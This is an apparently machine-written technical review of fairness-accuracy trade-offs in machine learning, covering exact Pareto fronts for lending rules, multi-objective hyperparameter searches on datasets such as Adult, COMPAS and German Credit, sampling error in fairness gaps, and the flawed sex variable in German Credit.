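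| Rule | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Lender's utility | Selection rate gap | Average benefit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the lender | p ≥ 0.33 | p ≥ 0.33 | 0.322 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Equal selection rates | p ≥ 0.26 | p ≥ 0.41 | 0.317 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Equal average benefit | p ≥ 0.44 | p < 0.73 | 0.206 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Equal average benefit, lower thresholds only | p ≥ 0.43 | p ≥ 0.84 | 0.129 | 0.44 | 0 |

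Closing the selection rate gap reduces the lender's utility by less than 2%, but closing the benefit gap reduces it by 36%. Equalising selection rates also widens the benefit gap from 0.26 to 0.32, because the extra loans in group 0 go to people with a p between 0.26 and 0.33, most of whom will default. So the choice of fairness metric here determines both how much utility the lender loses and what kind of rule it ends up with.

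The upper threshold appears because the lender can do little for group 0. Approving everyone above 1/2 is the best rule for that group, and even this gives it an average benefit of only 0.08. Group 1 averages 0.27 under the rule the lender prefers. Closing most of the gap therefore requires making group 1 worse off, and the front consists of the rules that do this with the least loss to the lender.

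To shrink the gap, the lender first approves people in group 1 whose p is below 1/3. At p = 0.2, for example, a loan costs the lender 0.2 and the applicant 0.6, so the gap shrinks at little expense to the lender. This is possible until everyone in group 1 has a loan. Wilms and Heitz find the switch between the two kinds of rule at such a point, with a threshold of 0.42 in group 0 and no refusals in group 1. After that, the lender has to refuse people who would benefit. Refusing someone with p close to 1 costs it about 1 unit for each unit of benefit removed, whereas refusing someone with p = 0.6 costs it 2, so it loses least for the same reduction in benefit by refusing the most reliable applicants. At a gap of zero, the lender approves 71% of group 1, of whom 55% will repay, and refuses the other 29%, of whom 81% would have repaid.

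### The objection that optimisation selects worse candidates

Favier and Calders (2025), in *Cherry on the Cake*, object to treating fairness as an optimisation problem because the optimal model may cherry-pick. In their terms, a model cherry-picks if it can approve one person and refuse another from the same group who has a higher probability of a positive outcome. They prove that an honest search for the best trade-off can produce such a model, although people often assume that only somebody acting in bad faith would build one.

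The main example is a college that must admit men and women with equal precision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 54 of the 60 women admitted will succeed, which is 90%, but only two thirds of the men will. The college does not want to admit fewer men, so it has to lower the precision for women to two thirds. It could admit 84 more women with an even chance of success, of whom 42 would succeed, making 96 successes among 144 women. Or it could admit 21 women who are certain to drop out, leaving 54 successes among 81. A college that regards each extra student as a burden will prefer the second option, although it wastes 21 places and may confirm a prejudice against women.

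Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, had already proved that requiring equal precision can make an upper threshold optimal. Approving an entire group gives a precision equal to its base rate. To reach a lower common precision, the decision-maker must leave out some of the group's best people, and it can approve the most people by leaving out only those at the very top. In one of their simulations, lower thresholds were optimal for both groups when the groups were the same size. When the group with the higher base rate was only a tenth of the other's size, an upper threshold became optimal for it, because the decision-maker lost less by adjusting the small group to match the larger one than by changing the larger one.

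Favier and Calders generalise this beyond precision. Suppose the fairness metric compares the groups on a measure, such as accuracy, that always rises when a group's decisions become more accurate for both repayers and defaulters. Then, apart from some degenerate cases, there is some division into groups and some performance metric for which every optimal model cherry-picks. Average benefit in the synthetic example is also such a measure, because within each group it equals accuracy minus the share of people who would default.

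Favier and Calders show that cherry-picking can occur, but they note that it does not occur for every metric or every division into groups. They leave open how often it occurs in practice. They expect it to be fairly common, because their proof relies on a minority for whom the achievable models are worse than for the majority, and poor data on marginalised groups often produce that situation.

One way to avoid cherry-picking is to choose a fairness metric that never requires it. Favier and Calders prove that for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, there is always an optimal model that does not cherry-pick, whatever the performance metric. For scores that average over a whole group, their condition amounts to the one in Wilms and Heitz, that B(p) must not change sign. Demographic parity permits careless selection in one group, as Hardt and colleagues warned,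 but a careless rule is less accurate than a threshold rule with the same selection rates, so it cannot be on the exact front for accuracy and demographic parity. However, these metrics may not measure what matters. In the synthetic example, equal selection rates left group 0 with more harmful loans.

A second reply is that the lender can choose any rule on the front and doesn't have to pick one at the fair end. It could stop at the last rule before the upper thresholds begin, which cuts the benefit gap from 0.26 to 0.18 and lowers the lender's utility by about 3%. However, a plot of utility against the gap doesn't show where the upper thresholds begin, so someone has to check whom each rule approves within each group.

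Banning upper thresholds does not help much here. The policy in the last row of the table uses only lower thresholds, and it closes the gap by refusing 91% of group 1. Group 1 ends up about as badly off as before, and the lender is much worse off. The underlying problem is that the score falls whenever the better-off group loses, even if nobody gains. Philosophers call this levelling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that enforcing group fairness in this way creates avoidable harm for everyone involved.

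Suppose the lender changes the fairness score, maximising the average benefit of the worse-off group instead of minimising the gap between groups. The fairest rule then approves people above 1/2 in group 0 and leaves group 1 at the lender's preferred threshold of 1/3. The groups' average benefits are 0.08 and 0.27, and the lender's utility is 0.297. Under the rule with no gap, both averages are 0.07 and the lender's utility is 0.206, so both groups and the lender are worse off. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves a related result for lower thresholds and for applicants who never lose by being approved. Putting more weight on the worse-off group never lowers either group's acceptance rate, whereas putting more weight on equality can lower the better-off group's rate. Someone who values equality for its own sake may still prefer the rule with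 no gap, but they would have to defend making both groups worse off.

Favier and Calders go further and advise practitioners to stop optimising for fairness, build a classifier with well-calibrated scores, and then apply an openly stated fairness policy to those scores. Wilms and Heitz prove that accurate probabilities and one threshold per group are enough to implement any rule on the front, so optimising for fairness and applying a policy to calibrated scores can lead to the same decisions. However, a person who chooses the thresholds directly cannot overlook an upper threshold, while a person who chooses a fairness score and accepts the thresholds that follow might.

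### Limits of the exact result

The theorem applies to a single fairness score built from one average per group. It does not cover equalised odds, which needs two averages per group. The exchange argument also fails there, because adjusting approvals at two values of p cannot in general keep both averages constant and still allow an improvement.

A separate threshold for each group may not be enough to satisfy equalised odds. Each group has an ROC curve, which plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves. According to Favier and Calders, Hardt and colleagues showed that equalised odds requires some cherry-picking unless the two groups' curves cross. The curves cross in the three-band example, so one threshold per group was enough there.

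Under the theorem, the lender can also set a separate rule for each group, which may be illegal. Leaving group membership out of the data may not prevent this, because other features can reveal it. In a test by Wilms and Heitz on census data, a gradient-based method without access to the sensitive attribute still approximated group-specific thresholds. If the features reveal little about the group, the exact front is only an upper bound on what the lender can achieve.

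Finally, the exact front assumes that the utilities are the same for everyone in a group and that p is correct. With estimated probabilities and a finite test set, the computed front is an estimate. The hyperparameter searches described earlier are further removed from the exact front. If they apply one cut-off to everyone's score, they can reach group-specific thresholds only indirectly, through how each trained model scores the two groups.

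## Six hundred searches pairing F1 with four fairness metrics

The exact fronts assume that the lender knows each applicant's probability of repaying. A practitioner with a real dataset has to train models and see what they achieve, as Robertson and colleagues did in a study published in October 2024. They paired F1 with each of four fairness metrics: the demographic parity gap, the equal opportunity gap, the equalised odds gap and a measure of individual fairness. Using each pair with five datasets and three model families gave 60 combinations, and they ran each combination with ten random seeds, for 600 runs in total.

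| Dataset | Records | Sensitive attribute | Positive outcomes | F1 if everybody gets the positive decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Sex | 70% | 0.82 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | Race | 53% | 0.69 |
| Bank Marketing | 764 | Age | 23% | 0.37 |
| Adult (US census) | 15,315 | Sex | 25% | 0.40 |
| Law School Admissions | 22,342 | Race | 25% | 0.40 |

The last column shows the F1 of a policy that gives everybody the positive decision, which is 2p / (1 + p) when a share p have a positive outcome. This policy has no gap between groups, so perfect fairness never requires a lower F1 than this. The value is high on German Credit and low on Bank Marketing and Adult.

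The model families were random forests, XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and small neural networks. Each NSGA-II run could try 1,000 combinations of settings within a day of processor time. Each tree method had five settings and the networks had six, and none of these settings referred to group membership.

### Measuring what a search loses on another metric

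To compare the fronts from two searches, Robertson and colleagues score both on the same objective pair. They define the contrast from metric i to metric j as

C(i, j) = H_j(front found by optimising j) − H_j(front found by optimising i),

where H_j is the hypervolume with performance and metric j as the axes, scaled to between 0 and 1. A large positive value means that the search on i left out models that matter for j. A value near zero means that it served j about as well as a direct search did.

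The 16 lending rules make a small test case. Take error (1 − accuracy) and the fairness gap as axes, with the reference point at (1, 1). Each rule then dominates a rectangle whose sides are its accuracy and 1 minus its gap. The front for accuracy and equal opportunity has four rules, and its hypervolume is

0.565 × 1 + 0.060 × 0.940 + 0.120 × 0.889 + 0.030 × 0.842 = 0.753.

The front for accuracy and demographic parity contains only the two most accurate of these rules. On the equal opportunity axes, they cover an area of 0.745 × 0.889 + 0.030 × 0.842 = 0.688. The contrast from demographic parity to equal opportunity is the difference between this area and the area covered by the full equal opportunity front, which is 0.066 before rounding. The contrast in the opposite direction is zero because the equal opportunity front includes both rules on the demographic parity front, so a lender who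 could run only one of these searches would lose nothing by choosing equal opportunity.

Nearly all of the 0.066 contrast comes from one missing rule, approving everybody, which has an accuracy of only 56.5%. A lender who would never use that rule loses very little. If the reference point moves to an error of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5, and the axes are rescaled to match, the contrast drops to 0.041. So contrast depends on the reference point, as hypervolume does, and you can't tell from the contrast alone which part of the front is missing.

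In this example the lender knows all 16 rules, so the loss comes entirely from discarding some of them. In a real search, contrast also includes the loss from models the search never trained.

### A fairness measure that ignores groups

The fourth metric is based on the idea that similar people should get the same decision. Similarity is hard to define, so Robertson and colleagues use the recorded outcome and count two applicants as similar if both would repay or both would default. They acknowledge that these outcomes may be biased.

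The idea comes from *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), which compares every member of one group with every member of the other. When outcomes are yes or no, a pair counts only if both people have the same outcome, and the penalty is the squared difference between their scores. Penalties cannot cancel, so if a borrower who repaid in group A scores lower than one who repaid in group B, the model is penalised even if another pair differs the opposite way. A perfect classifier has no penalty, and neither does a model that gives everybody the same score.

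Robertson and colleagues simplify this to an average over all pairs of people, including pairs from the same group. Their printed formula is

(1 / m²) × Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ| × |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ|,

where m is the number of people, y the outcome and ŷ the decision. Here the weight |yᵢ − yⱼ| is 1 when the outcomes differ, which is the opposite of what the idea requires. By this formula a perfect classifier gets the worst possible score, because it treats every repayer differently from every defaulter. Yet in their appendix, Robertson and colleagues treat a perfect classifier as satisfying the measure. When they discuss particular models, they also count people with the same outcome who get different decisions. The intended weight is therefore probably 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ|, although only the study's code can settle which version the searches minimised.

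With the intended weight, the measure simplifies to

2 × (TP × FN + FP × TN) / m².

It counts each approved repayer against each refused repayer, and each approved defaulter against each refused defaulter. Both it and the printed version contain only totals over both groups.

In the lending example, the mixed rule (high band in A, top two bands in B) and its reverse both approve 81 repayers and 19 defaulters in total. Both therefore score 0.194 on the individual measure, although their demographic parity gaps are 0 and 0.60. Berk and colleagues' original cross-group measure gives 0.183 and 0.275 for the two rules, so simplifying the measure removed a difference between them.

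A measure that ignores groups can also work against group fairness. Approving the top two bands in both groups scores 0.156, better than the mixed rule's 0.194. To equalise the selection rates, the mixed rule refuses 18 more repayers in group A, and the individual measure penalises the difference between each of them and all 81 repayers who still get loans. This penalty outweighs the gain from treating defaulters more evenly. The mixed rule also scores worse on the cross-group version, at 0.183 against 0.168, so ignoring groups is only part of the reason. Equalising rates between groups can require treating people with the same outcome differently, and both versions penalise that.

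The mixed rule is therefore no longer on the Pareto front when individual fairness is the objective. The table shows the contrasts among the three fairness metrics in the lending example, with accuracy as the performance metric and (1, 1) as the reference point.

| Fairness metric optimised | Loss on demographic parity | Loss on equal opportunity | Loss on individual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | – | 0.066 | 0.094 |
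| Equal opportunity | 0 | – | 0.001 |
| Individual fairness | 0.048 | 0.006 | – |

The whole of the 0.048 comes from losing the mixed rule. The 0.094 comes mostly from losing the rule that approves everybody.

### Which metrics conflicted on real data

The largest contrast that Robertson and colleagues single out is 0.337, between individual fairness and equal opportunity, for random forests on Adult. When they plotted the two fronts, these met only at the extremes, where the models either had too much error to be usable or were accurate but did badly on both metrics. This makes sense because the most accurate model belongs on both fronts, and giving everybody the same decision satisfies both metrics.

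Among the most accurate fifth of the models, the fronts diverged. In that range, models from the equal opportunity front had much less individual fairness than equally accurate models from the other front. The conflict on Adult affects models that somebody might choose, whereas the contrast between demographic parity and equal opportunity in the lending example came mainly from a rule that few lenders would want.

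The low share of positive outcomes on Adult may explain why these two metrics conflict so strongly. In terms of rates over the whole population, the individual measure is

2 × [p² × TPR × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p)² × FPR × (1 − FPR)].

With p = 0.25, the weights p² and (1 − p)² are about 0.06 and 0.56, so people with a negative outcome count nine times as much as people with a positive one. A model can get a low score by keeping its false positive rate close to zero, almost regardless of its true positive rate. The equal opportunity gap depends only on people with a positive outcome, so optimising the individual measure does very little to reduce it.

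On Law School, again with random forests, the contrast between individual fairness and each group metric was 0.234 for equal opportunity, 0.202 for equalised odds and 0.182 for demographic parity. The three group metrics hardly conflicted with one another, which is surprising at first because the base rates differ a lot. In the appendix's figures, 50 of every 92 White applicants are qualified (0.54), but only 1 of every 8 Black applicants (0.125). With these base rates, only random selection satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds exactly.

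A possible reason comes from the identity that splits the difference in selection rates into three terms. Its third term is the base-rate difference multiplied by TPR − FPR in the disadvantaged group. If a model is poor at telling qualified from unqualified Black applicants, this term is small, and the demographic parity gap is close to a weighted average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates. Reducing those differences then reduces all three gaps. The dataset has only three features, so models trained on it could plausibly have this weakness.

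### Why the Law School conflict is asymmetric

On Law School, optimising individual fairness led to a loss of about 0.2 on the group metrics, while optimising a group metric led to a loss of about 0.1 on individual fairness, according to the appendix. Robertson and colleagues describe the asymmetry the other way round in the main text, but the appendix gives values for both directions and fits their definition of contrast.

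They explain the asymmetry with a thought experiment about 100 applicants:

1. A perfect classifier admits the 50 qualified White applicants and the one qualified Black applicant. It satisfies individual fairness, but its demographic parity gap is 0.54 − 0.125 = 0.42. The appendix has 0.34 because it uses the 42 unqualified White applicants in place of the 50 qualified ones.
2. To equalise the selection rates, the university refuses four of the qualified White applicants and admits three unqualified Black applicants. It now admits 46 of 92 and 4 of 8, which is half of each group.
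3. Robertson and colleagues put the resulting violation of individual fairness at 24%, less than the violation of demographic parity in the first step.

The intended formula gives 0.065 for the last step, and the cross-group version gives 0.18. Both are below 0.42, as the argument requires. However, the all-pairs measure cannot exceed about 0.25 in this population, while a demographic parity gap can reach 1, so the raw numbers do not show which violation is worse.

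More seriously, the thought experiment can only explain a conflict with demographic parity, because a perfect classifier has no equal opportunity or equalised odds gap. The contrasts with those two metrics were larger, and they must come from the errors of imperfect models. The mechanism may be the same as on Adult, since the individually fair model in Robertson and colleagues' admissions case study rejects more applicants than the group-fair one.

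### How far the pattern depends on the data and the model

The conflicts varied strongly between datasets. Berk and colleagues had found something similar by adding a fairness penalty to a regression and increasing its weight step by step. Across six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and a law school dataset, individual fairness generally reduced accuracy more than group fairness did. But how the fairness notions compared depended so much on the dataset that they warned against general rules.

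Bank Marketing and Adult had similar patterns of conflict. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because both outcomes, subscribing to a bank's product and having a high income, are proxies for financial status. The similar shares of positive outcomes, 23% on one dataset and 25% on the other, would explain it equally well, because this share determines both the F1 of approving everybody and the weights in the individual measure. Law School might have helped to separate the two explanations, but they give its share of positive outcomes as 25% in their table of datasets and 51% in the thought experiment.

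Conflicts were also slightly stronger for models with lower error. For demographic parity and equalised odds, this fits the inequality from Matsui Smola and Smola, under which the better a model separates positive from negative outcomes, the harder it is to keep both gaps small. A practitioner who tests only a weak model family could therefore conclude that the metrics agree when they would conflict in a stronger one. For this reason, Robertson and colleagues recommend searching several model families.

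### Negative contrasts on COMPAS

For random forests on COMPAS, three of the contrasts were negative. The search that optimised F1 and demographic parity did better on the other fairness metrics than the searches that optimised those metrics directly.

| Optimised with F1 | Scored on | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equalised odds | −0.078 |
| Demographic parity | Individual fairness | −0.111 |
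| Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | −0.171 |

An exhaustive search that scored every model on the same data throughout could not produce these negative values. Its front for F1 and equal opportunity would contain the best available models for that pair, so no other selection from the same models could have a larger hypervolume. A negative contrast therefore means that the direct search missed some of the best models, or that the final scores come from different data than the search used.

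Robertson and colleagues trace all three values to a single model, so the values are not three separate findings. The model has an F1 of about 0.70 and the lowest unfairness on all four metrics. They compare it with a model that has an F1 of 0.73 but is less fair on every metric. The fairer model detains fewer of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend (a rate of 0.09, against 0.13), which brings their release rate closer to that of White defendants who reoffended. The demographic parity gap drops from 0.07 to 0.04 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.02 to 0.01.

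This model's F1 is barely higher than the F1 from releasing everybody. Since 53% of the defendants did not reoffend, releasing everybody gives an F1 of 0.69 and no unfairness on any of the four metrics. A model that releases nearly everybody will also do well on all four, and F1 penalises it only lightly. Such a model would look much worse if balanced accuracy were the performance metric.

Chance is a simpler explanation for this model than the one Robertson and colleagues offer. Each run tried 1,000 combinations of settings out of a very large number, and one search found a good combination that the others missed. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the fairness metrics interact within the space of settings, and that optimising several of them together can reach regions that two-objective searches cannot. But a two-objective search found this model, and the searches on the other metrics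 had the same settings available.

The negative values also give a rough idea of how much error the positive ones may contain. If an incomplete search can lower a contrast to −0.171 on COMPAS, it might raise one by a similar amount elsewhere, and the Law School contrasts are only 0.182 to 0.234. Robertson and colleagues report single values with no spread across the ten seeds. They could estimate the noise by computing the contrast between two runs that optimise the same pair from different seeds, which should average zero. The 0.337 on Adult is about twice the size of the most negative value, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

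Scaling may have enlarged the COMPAS values too. The two models' equal opportunity gaps differ by 0.01. On unscaled axes with a reference point of (1, 1), adding the fairer model to a front already containing the more accurate one would increase the hypervolume by 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. If all the models in a search have small gaps, rescaling the axis to the observed range turns small differences into large ones.

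### Later searches

Saini and colleagues, whose experiments with evolved training weights appeared in November 2025, also varied the performance metric, using accuracy and AUROC. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a model's scores rank positive cases above negative ones. Each search again had 1,000 evaluations and was repeated 20 times. They measured hypervolume on test data with the reference point fixed at (1, 1).

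| Objective pair | Datasets, out of 11, where evolved weights beat both alternatives |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and demographic parity | 10 |
| Accuracy and false negative fairness | 2 |
| AUROC and demographic parity | 7 |
| AUROC and false negative fairness | 5 |

In a statistical model of all the runs, the benefit of evolving the weights depended on the fairness metric, but there was no clear evidence that it depended on the performance metric. Saini and colleagues did not compute contrasts between the pairs.

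They suspect that demographic parity is easier to improve because a model can do it without helping anybody. In their example, a model rejects both members of group A and accepts three of the four members of group B. After reweighting, it still rejects both members of A but accepts only one member of B. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and the model still gets four of the six decisions right.

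In *FairRF*, the reference point is the worst value of each metric on any of the fronts, plus 0.5. This works for comparing algorithms within that study, but the resulting hypervolumes are not comparable with those of Saini and colleagues or with the scaled values used in the contrasts.

*VirnyFlow* (2025) cites the 2024 experiments and argues that searches should cover data preparation and fairness interventions as well as model settings. Robertson and colleagues also note that their fronts depend heavily on the quality of the search space, and they suggest adding bias-reduction methods to it. Adding them could change the contrasts considerably. If the options included group-specific cut-offs, a search on demographic parity could find rules like the mixed rule directly, while a search on the individual measure would still tend to discard them.

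## Accuracy paired with six fairness notions on German Credit

Robertson and colleagues varied the dataset, the model family and the fairness metric. *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy* (Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues, 2024) uses only the German Credit dataset and pairs accuracy with six fairness notions in turn. It reports a trade-off for just one notion.

### The notions and the baseline

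Each notion requires some quantity to be equal for men and women. Statistical parity is another name for demographic parity. As a baseline, Chowdhry and colleagues trained a logistic regression only for accuracy. This model gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of repaying. They used 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing, and ran the model thirty times.

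| Notion | Quantity compared | Men | Women | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Selection rate | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.118 |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 0.803 | 0.765 | 0.056 |
| Predictive equality | 1 − false positive rate | 0.433 | 0.550 | 0.178 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 0.897 | 0.828 | 0.079 |
| Overall accuracy equality | Accuracy | 0.765 | 0.726 | 0.049 |
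| Treatment equality | False negatives / false positives | 0.504 | 0.774 | 0.454 |

The baseline's accuracy was 75%, five percentage points higher than approving everybody would achieve. The original table does not specify which rate it gives for predictive equality. The other rows imply that it is the share of defaulters refused, but the gap between groups is the same either way.

Chowdhry and colleagues first apply a threshold from an earlier case study, under which a model is unfair if the gap is 0.06 or more. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. In the table, the baseline's gap is below 0.06 for predictive parity and overall accuracy equality, but not for the other four notions. They then run t-tests on the values for men and women, find a significant difference for all six notions, and conclude that the baseline is biased on all of them.

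### Six searches over model weights

Chowdhry and colleagues used NSGA-II to evolve the weights of the logistic regression directly rather than to tune hyperparameters, so there was no separate training step. Each solution is a list of nearly 60 numbers. They ran the search for 50,000 iterations with a population of 40 and 10 offspring per generation. Each search therefore tried about 50,000 models if an iteration means one model, or about 500,000 if it means one generation.

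| Notion | Gap, from the fairest model on the front to the most accurate | Trade-off reported |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0 to 2% | No |
| Predictive parity | 0 to 1% | No |
| Predictive equality | 0 to 7% | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | 0 to 0.07% | No |
| Overall accuracy equality | "negligible" increase | No |
| Treatment equality | 0 to 2% | No |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 72% along the predictive equality front and from 75% to 77% along the predictive parity front. These ranges should not differ so much, because all six searches had the same weights available and included accuracy as an objective. If the searches also used the same records, a model with 77% accuracy belongs on the predictive equality front too, because no model with 72% accuracy or less can dominate it. The predictive equality search therefore probably missed the high-accuracy end of its front.

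At the fair end of the trade-off, accuracy is 70% and the gap is zero, the same as approving everybody would give. The one reported trade-off therefore covers a narrow range, from approving everybody to models that are still less accurate than the baseline.

Chowdhry and colleagues did not score each front on the other five fairness notions, so their study gives no contrasts like those of Robertson and colleagues. It does not show whether the six searches found different models.

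### What a front of one point means

When Chowdhry and colleagues find no trade-off, they describe the result as a single model that is both accurate and fair. Strictly, that would be a front of one point, a model with both the highest accuracy and the smallest gap of all those considered. Their fronts are short but have more than one point, and the front for overall accuracy equality has three. A decision-maker still has a choice on each front, although the choice makes little difference to the gap.

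A front with only one point means that one of the models considered is best on both accuracy and fairness. This can happen only because the search missed a model. In the first lending example, if the lender had never found model A, model B would have been the whole front for accuracy and demographic parity. Model A is more accurate but has a larger gap, so adding it restores the trade-off.

Whether there is a trade-off can also depend on the fairness notion. In the three-band example, approving the high band in both groups is the most profitable rule and satisfies predictive parity exactly, so it is the only point on the Pareto front for profit and predictive parity. But the same rule has large demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, and reducing either gap lowers profit.

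Even a complete and exact front describes only one population and one set of features. *Algorithm Design* (2026) proves this for a setting in which fairness depends on the difference between the groups' errors. In that setting, accepting lower accuracy for both groups to gain fairness is justified only if the inputs are "group skewed", which roughly means that the same group has the lower error whichever group the algorithm tries to serve best. Other lenders' data may be group skewed even if German Credit is not.

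### How much the gaps vary by chance

A test set of 200 records from German Credit contains about 62 people recorded as women and 138 recorded as men. If a model approves 70% of both groups, the standard error of the difference in selection rates is

√[0.7 × 0.3 × (1/62 + 1/138)] = 0.07.

This is larger than the 0.06 threshold. A model with no true gap would exceed the threshold in about 39% of test sets, and a model with a true gap of 0.12 would stay within it in about 19%.

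Predictive equality is even noisier because it depends only on defaulters. With about 22 women and 38 men who defaulted, the gap between women and men has a standard error of 0.13, nearly twice the largest gap on the front where Chowdhry and colleagues report a trade-off. Accuracy varies along that front by two percentage points, or four people in a test set of 200.

Averaging over thirty runs does not remove the problem, because the average is of absolute gaps. If a gap is 0.05 in favour of men in one run and 0.05 in favour of women in the next, the average is 0.05, not zero. A model with no true gap has an average absolute gap of about 0.8 standard errors. That is 0.06 for predictive parity, about the same as the baseline's 0.056, and 0.11 for predictive equality. A model would therefore be classified as unfair on predictive equality under this threshold even if its false positive rates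 were identical.

The p-values from the t-tests match a calculation that treats the thirty runs as independent, but every run draws on the same 1,000 records. More runs would therefore make the p-values smaller without adding any information about borrowers.

A rough correction is to compare the differences between men and women with the standard errors for 1,000 separate people. The difference is then nearly four standard errors for statistical parity, about two for equal opportunity and predictive equality, and little more than one for predictive parity and overall accuracy equality. The evidence that the baseline treats the two recorded groups differently is strong for selection rates, but not for all six notions.

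### Why the best of many models looks too good

Sampling error affects a front more than a single model, because a search keeps the models with the best scores, including the lucky ones.

Suppose 50 models are equally accurate and all have a true gap of 0.12. With a standard error of 0.07, each has about a 5% chance of a measured gap below 0.02. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 94%. That model goes on the front and appears to have almost eliminated the gap. In practice the errors overlap because all the models share the same test records, so it may take more than 50 models to produce such a result, but Chowdhry and colleagues tried at least 50,000.

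They do not say which records they used to score the evolved models, and they report no check of the fronts on fresh data. The equal opportunity result suggests that the search fitted the weights closely to particular records. The whole dataset has 700 repayers, so changing the decision for one of them changes their group's true positive rate by at least 0.14 percentage points. The gap on the front never exceeds 0.07 points, which is smaller than that change, so the two groups' rates must happen to match almost exactly. If the 0.07 figure is right, such close matches are unlikely to recur with new applicants.

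Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of selection on the same dataset in *Mind the Gap*. They tuned a random forest by random search, with precision and recall as the two objectives, and used 60% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They chose the front on the validation data, then scored the same models on the test data, where some of them dominated others. They therefore report an optimistic test hypervolume, which uses the best of the returned models, and a pessimistic one, which uses the worst.

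| Models tried | Validation | Test, optimistic | Test, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

Increasing the number of models from 200 to 500 raised the validation hypervolume but lowered the pessimistic test hypervolume. For a linear model, the same increase lowered both test hypervolumes. Selection could distort a fairness front even more, because a fairness gap compares two groups that are each smaller than the full test set used for precision and recall.

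Recomputing the front on test data only partly solves the problem. Feurer and colleagues point out that this discards models a user might have picked. It also favours methods that return many models, because the models are then selected using the test data. This second objection applies to Saini and colleagues, who recompute the front on test data from their whole archive.

### Confidence intervals for the trade-off

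Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, give an example of the problem on COMPAS by plotting the same model's trade-off curve on two test splits. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one curve looks worse than the other.

Their method puts an interval around the smallest gap that any model of a given type can have at a given accuracy:

1. Train one neural network that takes the weight on fairness as an extra input. Changing this input moves along the curve without retraining.
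2. On separate calibration data, calculate a lower confidence limit for the network's accuracy and an upper limit for its gap, each with at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong.
3. With at least 95% probability both limits hold, so a model with at least that accuracy and at most that gap exists. The smallest possible gap at that accuracy cannot be larger.
4. For the lower end of the interval, allow for better models that the network missed. Taufiq and colleagues train a few more models separately and lower the limit by the largest amount by which any of them beats the network.

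The upper limit is valid even if the network is poorly trained, but the lower limit is less reliable because the extra models may also miss the best trade-off.

German Credit has so few records that the interval would be too wide to be useful. For a model that gets 75% of 200 calibration records right, the simplest of Taufiq and colleagues' formulas, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a lower limit of 65% for accuracy. The usual normal approximation gives 69%. Approving everybody achieves 70% with no gap in selection rates, so neither limit would show that the model is better than that. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that needing separate calibration data is a problem when data are scarce.

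Their guarantee applies to one point on the curve at a time. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) bounds the error along the whole front for linear models that must serve two groups. The error shrinks with the inverse square root of each group's sample size. It can affect the groups unevenly, making one group's predictions worse while improving the other's. The same square-root rule applies to testing. Reducing the standard error of the parity gap from 0.07 to 0.02 would take about 2,450 test records, more than twice the size of the dataset.

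Often the only question is whether some model is fairer than the current one and at least as accurate. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) test this in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*. They search for a better model on one part of the data and test the single best candidate on the other part, so a model that looked better by chance in the search has no advantage in the test. Because the result depends on the split, they repeat the procedure and conclude that an improvement is possible only if the median p-value is below half the usual significance level. Unlike the thirty-run t-tests, this does not count repeated splits as new evidence. They applied the test to a hospital's algorithm for selecting patients for extra care and found that large gains in fairness were possible without losing accuracy.

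Two other methods estimate the front itself. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides an estimator and a test of whether a given algorithm lies on the front. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest possible error at each demographic parity or equal opportunity gap. The second method needs only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. If a search reports a front better than this limit, sampling error is a likely cause. For German Credit, however, one would first have to estimate those probabilities from the same few records.

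### The sex variable in German Credit

More data of the same kind would not make the comparison between men and women valid, because the dataset does not record each person's sex. It combines sex and marital status in one variable. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, documents that single men share a code with women who are not single, so researchers cannot recover sex from this variable. Grömping showed in a 2019 report that the documentation most researchers used is wrong to say that each code covers people of one sex.

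Chowdhry and colleagues noticed that the data seemed to contain no single women, and took this for a bias in the sample. It more likely results from the faulty documentation. They count everyone with the shared code as a woman, but some of these people are men.

The gap between the recorded groups can therefore be zero even when a model approves women and men at different rates. Suppose half the people with the shared code are women and the other half are single men, and a model approves 60% of the women and 80% of the men. The selection rate for that code is 70%. If the model also approves 70% of everybody else, the search records perfect statistical parity despite the 20-percentage-point gap between the women and men who share the code.

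The six fronts still show how accuracy trades off against gaps between two groups of borrowers, subject to the sampling problems above, but they are not evidence about fairness to women. The same applies to the German Credit results of Robertson and colleagues, who also used sex as the sensitive attribute, but not to their results on the other four datasets.

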